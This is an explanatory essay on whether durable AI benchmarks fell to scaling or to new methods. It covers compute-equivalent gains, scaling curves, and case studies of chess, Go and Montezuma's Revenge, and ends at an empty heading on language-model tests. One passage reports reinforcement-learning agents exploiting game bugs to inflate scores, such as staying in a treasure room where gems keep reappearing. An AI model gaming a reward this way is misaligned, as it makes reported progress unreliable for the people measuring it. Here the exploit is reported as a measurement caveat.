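# Whether long-unsolved AI benchmarks are solved by scaling or by new methods

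## What scaling and a new method mean, and how to tell which one solved a test

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of questions, images or games, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. The score is usually the share of items a system gets right. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected 3,765 benchmarks from computer vision and language processing and sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. In 460 of them the record climbed steadily, in 378 it came close to its final level early and hardly moved afterwards, and in 241, more than a fifth, it stayed almost flat for a time and then rose sharply. Sudden jumps are therefore common, but the study sorted the histories only by shape, so it doesn't show what caused them.

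A flat record is ambiguous too. It may reflect saturation, meaning top scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. (The real maximum is often below 100% because some answer keys contain mistakes.) Or the record may be stuck far below the maximum because nobody knows how to do better or few people are trying. A durable benchmark is a test on which the best AI score stayed far below the human level for years or through several generations of models, as chess was for decades. Several durable benchmarks have since been solved quickly, and AI forecasters disagree about why. If the cause was more computing power applied to the same method, forecasters can predict progress by extrapolating the growth of computing power, which is less reliable if the method changed.

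### Where the computing power goes

"Compute" usually means the amount of arithmetic a system performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A language model uses compute at several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning can follow, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. Test-time compute is the compute a system uses to answer a question after its main training is finished. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord identifies reinforcement learning and test-time compute as the two things developers have been scaling up since late 2024.

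A model uses training compute once and test-time compute every time it answers. Within limits, one can replace the other. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), treats a tenfold increase in training compute as equivalent to ten to a hundred times more test-time compute. It caps this substitution at a few factors of ten, beyond which a task too hard for a small model stays too hard, however long the model works on it.

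### Scaling, method change, and why they blur

Scaling means using more compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without changing the method. A new method changes what the system does in training or at test time. The two are hard to separate in practice because a team with a promising new idea and a larger budget will naturally use both at once.

Suppose a test on which the record goes from 10% to 70% when a new system appears, and suppose that the new system used a new method and a hundred times the compute. These invented figures show what might lie behind the jump:

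| | Old compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10% | 16% |
| New method | 12% | 70% |

Extra compute alone would have added 6 points and the new method alone 2, but together they added 60. The other 52 points came from combining them and can't be sensibly divided between the two.

Cases like this are probably common. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) observes that techniques applied after pretraining often work only once the model is large enough. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought is a likely example, because there is nothing to reward until the model sometimes succeeds. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes this point and adds that nobody has measured the effect cleanly.

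Some systems are hard to classify under these definitions. A system that writes a thousand attempts at a question and submits the best one is doing something new, but it also uses a thousand times the test-time compute of a single attempt. Whether to count that as scaling depends on what one wants to predict, and each case needs its own argument.

### Three checks

The historical record usually contains only two of the four figures in such a table: the old method's result with the old compute, and the new method's result with the new compute. To say what solved a test, one has to estimate the other two or find an experiment that came close to measuring them. This gives three checks, which apply to chess as well as to recent tests of reasoning.

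1. The old-method check: would the old method have reached the score with an affordable amount of extra compute?
2. The same-compute check: does the new method reach the score at the old compute?
3. The rivals check: did rival systems with similar compute but another method fail?

If the old method would have solved the test with more scale, scaling was sufficient, and the new method saved time or money. If the old method would still have failed and the new one succeeds at the old compute, the method change solved the test. If neither change is enough alone, as in the invented example above, a new method that needed scale solved the test.

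*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute grows eightfold in about a year and a half and a thousandfold in nearly five years. So a new method that needs an eighth of the compute to reach a result brings that result forward by about a year and a half, if the trend holds and the old method keeps improving with more compute.

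An old method may not keep improving as compute is added. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time training language models on mathematics problems while varying the design of the training. Some changes only made training faster. For example, a scheme that kept the processors from sitting idle reached roughly the same final pass rate with less compute. Other changes affected the final pass rate itself. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated rate from 52% to 61%. This difference decides the old-method check, because extra compute can make up for a slower method but not for a final pass rate below the target. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, makes the same point about cost: the price of reaching a given score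 is finite only if the system can reach that score at all.

The same-compute check goes wrong most easily when people compare training compute and forget the compute used per answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran leading models on seven benchmarks with varying test-time compute budgets. With the budgets evaluators typically use, the models scored well below what they could reach with more compute on advanced mathematics, very hard expert questions and computer-security tasks. The gap was much smaller on a health benchmark and two software-engineering benchmarks. A new system that uses fifty times more compute per answer than its predecessor may therefore owe its lead to the extra compute, to a degree that depends on the test.

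The rivals check has the advantage of relying on systems that somebody actually built, but it is weak evidence on its own. Rivals can fail because they barely tried or because they executed poorly. Even small details of execution can matter. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, arithmetic precision made a nine-point difference to the performance ceiling. The check is most convincing when several well-funded teams worked seriously on the test, spent at least as much as the winner, and still fell far short.

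### Measuring a method in units of compute

Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a single measure for comparing very different kinds of improvement. To calculate it, researchers compare two models trained with the same compute C, one with the old method and one with the new, and estimate the larger amount of compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new one. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method needs five times the compute, the gain is 5.

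A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace it with a function f. For every amount of compute C,

the new method at compute C/f(C) matches the old method at compute C.

The first case is a method with f(C) = 8 at every amount of compute C. It matches the old method with one-eighth of the compute, so the factor of 8 can be measured in a small experiment and will still hold in the largest training run.

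Now take a method whose gain grows with scale: f(C) = (C/10^15)^(1/3), so that every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten.

| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | What the method with the constant gain needs | Growing gain f(C) | What the method with the growing gain needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 1 | 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 1.25 × 10^17 | 10 | 10^17 |
| 10^21 | 1.25 × 10^20 | 100 | 10^19 |
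| 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^23 | 1,000 | 10^21 |

A team that tests both ideas at 10^15 operations sees an eightfold saving from the first and none from the second, so it keeps the first and drops the second. Above roughly 5 × 10^17 operations the second idea is better, and at 10^24 it is better by a factor of 125. A more careful experiment at 10^15 operations would not have helped, because the second idea's gain did not exist at that scale.

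Ordinary scaling exponents can produce this kind of growth. If the old method's error shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.06) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−0.09), the gain at equal error grows as C^(1 − 0.06/0.09), which is the cube root in the example. Those exponents are close to the ones Gundlach and colleagues fitted when they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced.

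When the gain grows with scale, its size also depends on whether it is measured from the old method's compute or the new method's. At 10^21 operations the function f gives 100, because the new method matches an old-method run of that size with a hundredth of the compute. But a developer who spends 10^21 operations on the new method gets what the old method would deliver at 10^24, which is a gain of 1,000 by the calculation of Davidson and colleagues. Both figures are correct, so a quoted gain is incomplete without the scale and the method whose compute is counted.

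The measure also depends on the task. A model that learns to use a calculator may improve greatly at arithmetic and not at all at reading comprehension, whereas more pretraining tends to help on most tasks. If the old method levels off below the new one's score, no C′ exists and f is undefined. For durable benchmarks this result is interesting, because it means a firm "no" on the old-method check.

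### Points per doubling, and where they run out

The old-method check requires extending the old method's curve beyond the compute anyone has used with it, usually by assuming a log-linear relation, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. METR notes that many studies of test-time compute report roughly this pattern. Say a system scores 20% and gains 5 points per doubling. It reaches 80% after twelve doublings, at 4,096 times the original compute, and 100% after sixteen, at 65,536 times. The last 5 points require doubling the total compute again. The relation can't hold beyond that point, because a seventeenth doubling would give 105%.

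The line has to bend before then, and in practice it bends early. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate in their training runs followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived, and B the steepness. With a starting score of zero, a ceiling of 90% and B = 1, the score is 18% at a quarter of C_mid, then 30%, 45%, 60% and 72% over the next four doublings. Each doubling adds between 12 and 15 points, so with a little noise in the data this part of the curve looks like a straight line. Extending that line for three more doublings at the same average rate gives about 112%, while the curve gives 87%.

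An analyst who fits the straight stretch will therefore tend to conclude that scaling would have solved the test, and this bias is worst when the target score is near the top of the scale. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better at small compute can be worse at large compute, so an early lead for the old method doesn't show that it would have stayed ahead.

Part of the problem is that percentage scores have an upper limit. METR describes an alternative, the "number of nines", defined as −log10(1 − p) for a success rate p. A rate of 90% counts as 1, 99% as 2 and 99.9% as 3. This scale has no upper limit, so a steady trend on it can continue. It also shows the step from 99% to 99.9% as a large improvement, which it is for anyone who depends on the system. However, changing the scale can create or hide apparent jumps, and mistakes in a benchmark's answer key still limit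 scores. If 5% of the key is wrong, a flawless solver scores about 95%, or 1.3 nines, whatever the method or compute.

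## Chess and Go: faster search in one, learned evaluation in the other

Chess and Go suit the three checks unusually well. Their rules stayed the same, programmers worked on both for decades, and researchers have records of many programs' speed and playing strength. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. In Go, no program beat a professional on the full-sized board without a head start until October 2015.

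Elo ratings measure playing strength in both chess and Go. A player is expected to win about 75% of games against an opponent rated 200 points lower, and about 91% against one rated 400 points lower. Unlike a percentage score, an Elo rating has no maximum.

### How a chess program searches

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up features such as the pieces on the board and the safety of the king. It can't search to the end of the game because there are too many possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, or roughly 10^123 sequences.

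Alpha-beta search skips most of this tree and still finds a move as good as the one a complete search to the same depth would find. Suppose the program has established that move A leaves it a pawn ahead against the best defence. If it then finds a reply to move B that wins one of its knights, it can drop B at once, because the opponent will choose that reply or a stronger one. The program applies this rule at every level of the tree.

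The saving is largest when the program examines strong moves first. In the best case, each extra level multiplies the work by the square root of the number of legal moves, or about 6 instead of 35 in chess. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a chess program must run six times faster to search one level deeper, which fits this calculation.

Chess programs play better when they search deeper. Grace describes a 1970s experiment in which versions of the chess machine Belle, differing only in speed, played one another. Each extra level of search added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings and speeds of programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the compute was associated with 242 more points. That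 is about 190 points for a sixfold increase, close to Belle's gain per level.

### The road to Deep Blue

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe how their team's chess machines went from searching 500,000 positions a second to more than 100 million. The first machines, ChipTest and Deep Thought, used a special chip to generate moves, and in 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. The 1996 version of Deep Blue had 216 chess chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, but lost to Kasparov 4–2. The 1997 version had 480 chips, averaged 126 million positions a second, and won the rematch 3.5–2.5.

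In three minutes, the 1997 version of Deep Blue searched about 12 levels deep and followed some forcing lines much further. At the same speed, a full search of 12 levels without alpha-beta pruning would have taken more than 800 years.

The team had planned on 200 Elo points for every tenfold increase in speed, and by that rule the extra speed added only 20 to 80 points between the two matches. Campbell and his colleagues judged the search good enough and spent most of the year on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. Six games are too few to show how much the evaluation changes helped. They were strictly a change of method, but a gradual one of the kind chess programmers had been making for decades.

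Computer chess ratings show no jump at Deep Blue. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since 1951, and Grace found smooth gains of around 50 rating points a year over four decades. The 1997 match drew attention because chess programs had passed the level of the best human.

### How much was hardware

Published estimates of how much hardware contributed to progress in chess differ widely. Thompson and colleagues found that compute explains 88% of the variation in ratings across 31 programs. Grace attributed about half of all progress to hardware and called the estimates very noisy.

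The 88% figure probably overstates how much of the improvement compute caused. Speed and software improved together, so a regression on speed alone also attributes the gains from better software to speed. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that their figure for compute implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. Grace raises a similar objection to an older argument that deeper search explained the whole rise in ratings from 1978 to 1989, which would mean that software contributed nothing in those eleven years.

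Running old software on new machines better separates the effects of hardware and software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The old version needed about 32 times the compute to match the new one, but good consumer processors became only about 8 times faster over that period. The faster processor closed 30% to 50% of the Elo gap, depending on the measure used, which leaves 50% to 70% for software. The newer Stockfish uses a small neural network to evaluate positions, so the software share may have been lower in earlier decades.

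Some of the progress credited to software also depended on compute. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that programmers used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in chess engines, such as endgame tables, opening books and learned heuristics. An old machine can use this knowledge but could not necessarily have produced it.

Chess is a clear case of scaling an old method. Deep Blue ran alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation on much faster hardware. Hardware that fast would also have become cheaper quickly without Deep Blue. Hsu (1999) calculated in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that a newer manufacturing process could put four chess processors on one chip, which would be faster than the entire 1997 machine.

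For the same-compute check, Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Better software could therefore have reached that level on the hardware of the time, but nobody had written it yet. The rivals check is not very informative, because Deep Blue had no rival with comparable hardware. Scaling was sufficient in chess, and later software reduced the compute needed.

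### Why the chess recipe failed in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and score by surrounding territory. According to Silver and colleagues, a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. Even with perfect move ordering, a 12-level alpha-beta search takes about 130,000 times as much work in Go as in chess.

Evaluation was probably the bigger obstacle. Counting pieces gives a usable score in chess, but Go stones are all alike, and whether a group survives may depend on moves too far ahead for the program to search. Researchers widely believed that a good evaluation function for Go was intractable. Without one, a faster machine only searches more positions that it can't evaluate accurately. Progress was slow but steady. Grace estimates that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is one free move given to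 the weaker player to even out the game.

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, removed the need for a hand-written evaluation. The program runs thousands of simulated games from the current position, each in four steps:

1. It follows the moves that have done best so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in its tree, it adds that position.
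3. It plays the game out to the end with fast, partly random moves, called a rollout, and records the winner.
4. It updates the win rate of every move along the path.

At the end of the search, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The rules determine who won each simulated game, so the program needs no formula for evaluating unfinished positions. It also spends most of its effort on promising moves, which makes the search tree lopsided. Programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9-by-9 board. In 2008 the developers of one such program, MoGo, ran it on supercomputers in the hope of beating a professional on the full board.

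Grace reports experiments with MoGo and another program, Pachi, in which each doubling of the simulated games added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains as the number grew. Zen, a leading program, gained close to one amateur rank a year between 2009 and 2013, but the strongest programs still played at amateur level when AlphaGo appeared, nearly ten years after the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search.

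### AlphaGo: search guided by learned judgement

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. A policy network proposes likely moves, so the search considers fewer options. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. Without any search, the resulting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

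DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games, but the network memorised the results and did badly on new positions. DeepMind then trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The final network evaluated positions nearly as accurately as rollouts with the strong policy network, using 15,000 times less computation.

During search, each move's priority is

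Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result of simulations through move a in position s, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries moves with a high P early, but a move's bonus shrinks with every visit. To judge a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. With this mixture, AlphaGo won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two.

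AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games, the hand-made input features and the rollouts. It has one network that outputs move probabilities and a value, and it starts from random play. In each self-play position it runs a search, which usually finds a better move than the network alone would choose. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind later used a related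 combination of learning and search for mathematics in AlphaProof.

A tournament at five seconds per move compared the versions. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Player | Elo | Playing hardware | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Human games, then self-play, over several months |
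| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's algorithm |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 29 million self-play games in 40 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 | No search | Same network |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network. Without search, the network still nearly matches AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs. But the network learned by imitating search results during training, so its strength also comes partly from search, and training compute replaced some of the compute used in play.

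AlphaGo Zero played on modest hardware, but training it took far more computation. A three-day training run produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. At 150 moves a game, a single machine working at that speed would have needed more than nine years to play them. The later 40-day run would have taken it about 55 years.

### The three checks in Go

Older Go programs could not have matched AlphaGo with a practical amount of compute. AlphaGo's record of 494 wins in 495 games corresponds to a lead of roughly 1,080 Elo points. At 100 points per doubling of compute, the older programs would have needed nearly eleven doublings, or close to 2,000 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues found that the compute used by Go programs had doubled about every year since 1990, so closing the gap would have taken at least a decade at that rate, and longer if the gain per doubling kept shrinking.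 In theory, the older programs could still have caught up, because Monte Carlo tree search approaches perfect play with unlimited simulations.

AlphaGo's results also suggest that hardware at playing time mattered less than the networks. The distributed version had 22 times as many GPUs as the single-machine version and won 77% of its games against it, a lead of about 210 Elo points, or less than 50 per doubling of GPUs.

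The best evidence for the same-compute check is an experiment with AlphaGo Zero's network design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and combined each with the same search at five seconds per move. Changing to a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. These gains came from design, but the training games had already taken a great deal of compute to generate.

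Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned to judge Go positions from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. They used less compute and simpler learning methods, so their results don't show how much scale alone mattered.

Comparing DeepMind's program with its rivals is a weak way to separate method from scale. Grace notes that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, and they lacked DeepMind's resources. The most useful comparison is MoGo, which fell short of professional strength even on a supercomputer. Together, the evidence points to a new method that needed scale.

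*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the learned approach from Go to chess. Until then, the strongest chess programs had depended on years of tuning by hand, and their hand-written evaluation had been good enough to win before the learned approach did.

### Did Go have to wait for the hardware?

It is still disputed how much of Go's progress depended on compute that was unavailable earlier. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 points in Go, almost the same as in chess, but that compute explained only 49% of the variation in strength. They also estimated that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times the compute of Deep Blue, based on a rough assumption about how many processors each modern chip contains, and they say the true figure may be much larger.

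Both findings are compatible with either view. The strongest Go programs had both the new method and the most compute, so a regression can't separate their effects. AlphaGo also used more hardware than a good design needed, since AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 with a twelfth as many TPUs.

The case for waiting is strongest for training. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. If training compute had also doubled every year, a team in 2007 would have had about a thousandth as much and needed roughly four years to reach the same point. That is perhaps not impossible for a team that already knew the method would work, but any other team would also have had to run its failed attempts at that speed.

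## Montezuma's Revenge: rewards for exploring new states

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game, gives a beginner almost no results to learn from. In Go, even a program that plays at random gets results, because every finished game has a winner. The player in Montezuma's Revenge explores a pyramid full of traps and scores by collecting keys and gems, opening doors and killing enemies. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image and matched humans at many of them, but it scored 0 at Montezuma's Revenge, where the average human score is 4,753.

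### Why random play fails

DQN estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Until it has earned some points, its estimates are uninformative, so it has to find the first reward by luck. In the first room it must climb ladders, dodge a moving creature, pick up a key, then go back and open a door.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. A step is one decision, which usually lasts four frames. Many sequences of actions lead to the key. If only one sequence of 100 actions did, a random player choosing among the Atari controller's 18 actions would find it about once in 10^125 tries.

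A random player has almost no chance of finishing the first level. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), this requires collecting three of the four keys and visiting at least 15 of the 24 rooms. If a random player leaves the first room once every 3 million steps and then gets from each room to the next one time in ten, which is probably generous, the thirteen further rooms multiply the expected number of steps by 10^13, to about 3 × 10^19. The longest training runs of that period lasted about 5.5 billion steps, roughly five billion times fewer.

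The rarity of the first reward explains only part of DQN's score. DQN trained for 200 million frames, or 50 million steps, and a random player would have found the key more than a hundred times in that many steps. Later agents without special exploration methods reliably reached about 2,500 points, so DQN probably also learned poorly from rare successes.

### Pseudo-counts

One remedy is to give the agent extra reward for reaching states it has rarely seen. If N(x) is the number of visits to state x, a bonus proportional to 1/√N(x) shrinks with each visit. This works in small problems, but a video game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice, so the counts are nearly always zero.

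Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen and ρ′ its probability after the model has seen that screen once more. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where n̂ is the total count. Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

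N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen's estimated probability ρ is 1% and seeing it once more raises ρ to 1.98%, the pseudo-count N̂ is 1. If ρ rises only to 1.02%, N̂ is about 50. The agent's bonus is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, 0.05 at a count of 1 and 0.007 at a count of 50. Similar screens share part of their count, so a slightly changed screen doesn't earn the full bonus again.

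After 50 million frames, a modified DQN with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had visited two. The size of the gain depended on the agent. With A3C, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, the bonus raised the average score after 200 million frames from 0.06 to only 142.5. The average score reached 1,127 when losing a life no longer counted as the end of a game during training.

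### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a simpler way to measure novelty. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on screens the agent has visited. For each step, the bonus is the predictor's squared error on the next screen s:

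i_t = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

The error is small for familiar screens and larger for new ones. Training rescales this error to a steady size and adds it to the points from the game as a bonus.

Some earlier bonuses rewarded an agent for failing to predict the next screen. Such an agent can get stuck watching something random, such as television static, because its predictions never improve. RND avoids this problem by having the agent predict a random network's output, which depends only on the current screen. Burda and colleagues tested this by having the agent predict the next screen's features instead, keeping the rest of the method the same. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent couldn't predict whether it would cross from one room to another. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400.

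RND doesn't fully solve the problem, since real static would keep producing new screens. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards improvement in prediction instead of prediction error, and its agent made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

An agent trained with RND and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 8,152. It often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. To finish, the player must save two keys for the last doors and give up the immediate reward for opening nearer ones. RND's bonus was too small to make up for that loss.

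### Go-Explore and Agent57

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argued that bonuses have two weaknesses. A bonus disappears as the agent collects it, so an agent that moves to another area may have no reward left to lead it back to an unexplored edge. The random actions that help it discover new places also disturb the long, precise route back to a promising one. Their algorithm saves places and returns to them before exploring further:

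1. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels and treats screens that look the same at that size as one "cell".
2. It picks a cell from its archive, with a preference for rarely visited ones.
3. It restores the emulator to the saved state for that cell.
4. It takes 100 random actions and saves any new cell, or any better route to a known one.

In the calculation above, saving the game in every room would turn the factor of 10^13 into about 130 short attempts. The actual search needed far more because it also had to explore dead ends. It took 640 million frames on average to finish the first level. It used no neural network and took about 11 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores, so the idea probably didn't depend on better hardware.

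The search produces a sequence of actions that works only if the game behaves the same way every time. A neural network then learns from ten such sequences while the emulator adds random variation. Training starts near the end of a sequence and moves the starting point back as the network succeeds. The trained network scored 43,763, higher than a human expert's 34,900.

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) kept the exploration bonus. It trains a family of policies, some that explore heavily and others that only maximise the score, and learns which to use in each game. It beat the average human score on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, although most of its tests had little random variation.

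### Scores at equal experience

The table lists mean scores and the number of game frames. The Go-Explore frame totals are estimates. Each final network needed ten successful searches, and only 57% of searches without game-specific knowledge finished the first level. Each search ran for 1.2 billion frames, so the searches for one network took about 21 billion frames. The second phase took another 4.35 billion.

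| System | Game frames | Mean score | Same agent without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 50 million | 2,461 | 2 rooms visited instead of 15 |
| A3C with pseudo-counts | 200 million | 142.5 | 0.06 |
| PPO with RND | 1.97 billion | 8,152 | 2,497 |
| PPO with RND, longer run | 16 billion | 10,070 | – |
| Ape-X and IMPALA, no bonus | up to 22 billion | about 2,500 | – |
| Go-Explore | about 25 billion | 43,763 | – |
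| Go-Explore with game knowledge | about 11 billion | 666,474 | – |
| Agent57 | up to 90 billion | above 4,753 | – |

More experience alone was not enough. PPO without a bonus scored 2,497 after about 2 billion frames, and Ape-X and IMPALA, two agents built for very large training runs, scored about the same with up to eleven times as many. These are different algorithms, so their scores don't form a single learning curve, but none of them shows any sign of exceeding 2,500. The answer on the old-method check is therefore close to a firm "no", and the runs at equal frames show that the bonus caused the improvement. With RND, training on eight times as many frames raised the score by less than a quarter.

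Agent57 relied much more on scale. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored 3,094 on the game Alien after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. A successor, MEME, reached 83,683 on the same game after 1 billion frames, so better methods also replaced much of the training experience.

High scores on Montezuma's Revenge don't always mean progress through the game. In 51 of the 57 Go-Explore searches that finished the first level, the best-scoring recording relied on a bug that holds the player in a treasure room where gems keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded those recordings before Go-Explore's second phase. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another bug, which lets an agent collect the reward for the same key repeatedly.

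### Did Go-Explore have unfair help?

Researchers debated Go-Explore's use of saved states, because a robot can't return to an earlier moment in the real world and most rival agents had to cope with random variation throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that most reinforcement learning happens in simulators and that their final network faced random variation in its tests. They also noted that a common form of Monte Carlo tree search scored 0 at this game even when it could plan inside the emulator, so access to saved states doesn't solve the problem by itself. Saved states do greatly reduce computation, since replaying the route to each cell would have raised the number of frames needed to finish the first level from 640 million to 33 billion.

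Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) answered the objection in *First return, then explore*, published in *Nature* in 2021. They trained a network to return to each cell by playing, without restoring any saved state, and it scored 97,728.

That version relied instead on game-specific cells, which recorded the player's position, room, level and keys. Small hand-written programs read this information from the screen. The same knowledge raised the 2019 score from 43,763 to 666,474, although the final network still played from the screen image alone, and Go-Explore beat the human expert without the extra knowledge. But neither paper has a result that avoids both saved states and game-specific cells. *TopoExplore* (2026) also uses game-specific cells for Montezuma's Revenge, building them directly from the console's memory.

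Learning from human play avoids most of the exploration problem. Ape-X scored 2,500, while a related agent that learned from human demonstrations scored 29,384. Results like this show that finding the route is harder than learning to follow it, but they are weak evidence of whether an agent can explore on its own. Go-Explore's second phase also learns from demonstrations, but those come from its own search.

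### Results beyond this game

Exploration bonuses mainly helped on Montezuma's Revenge and a few similar games. Burda and colleagues tested RND on six games with rare rewards. On Venture, it scored 1,859, while PPO alone scored 0. On Private Eye, it scored 8,666, compared with 105 for PPO and 69,571 for the average human. It made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and neither agent earned any points on Pitfall.

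*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several exploration bonuses on the same agent, training each version for 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, the pseudo-count bonus from 2016 reached 5,000 points and matched the newer bonuses, so some of the apparent progress between papers came from better underlying agents. On games that are easy to explore, the bonuses could lower the score. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported that count-based exploration was still not the usual choice in practice.

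Go-Explore proved more general, at least in simulators. The 2019 version found no reward on Pitfall without game-specific knowledge. The 2020 version adjusted its cells automatically, scored 6,954 there against a human average of 6,463, and beat the human average on all eleven difficult games that Ecoffet and colleagues selected. They also tried it on a simulated robot arm that earns a reward only when it puts an object on the correct shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus also found none, although it used the same cells and trained for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's search. After its second phase, Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of trials.

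Neither approach has made the game easy for reinforcement learning agents in general. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compares six agents across many Atari games. All six beat the human score at Gopher, but none did at Montezuma's Revenge, where three scored 0 and the best scored 2,890.

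## Winograd schemas, MMLU and MATH: tests solved mostly by larger language models

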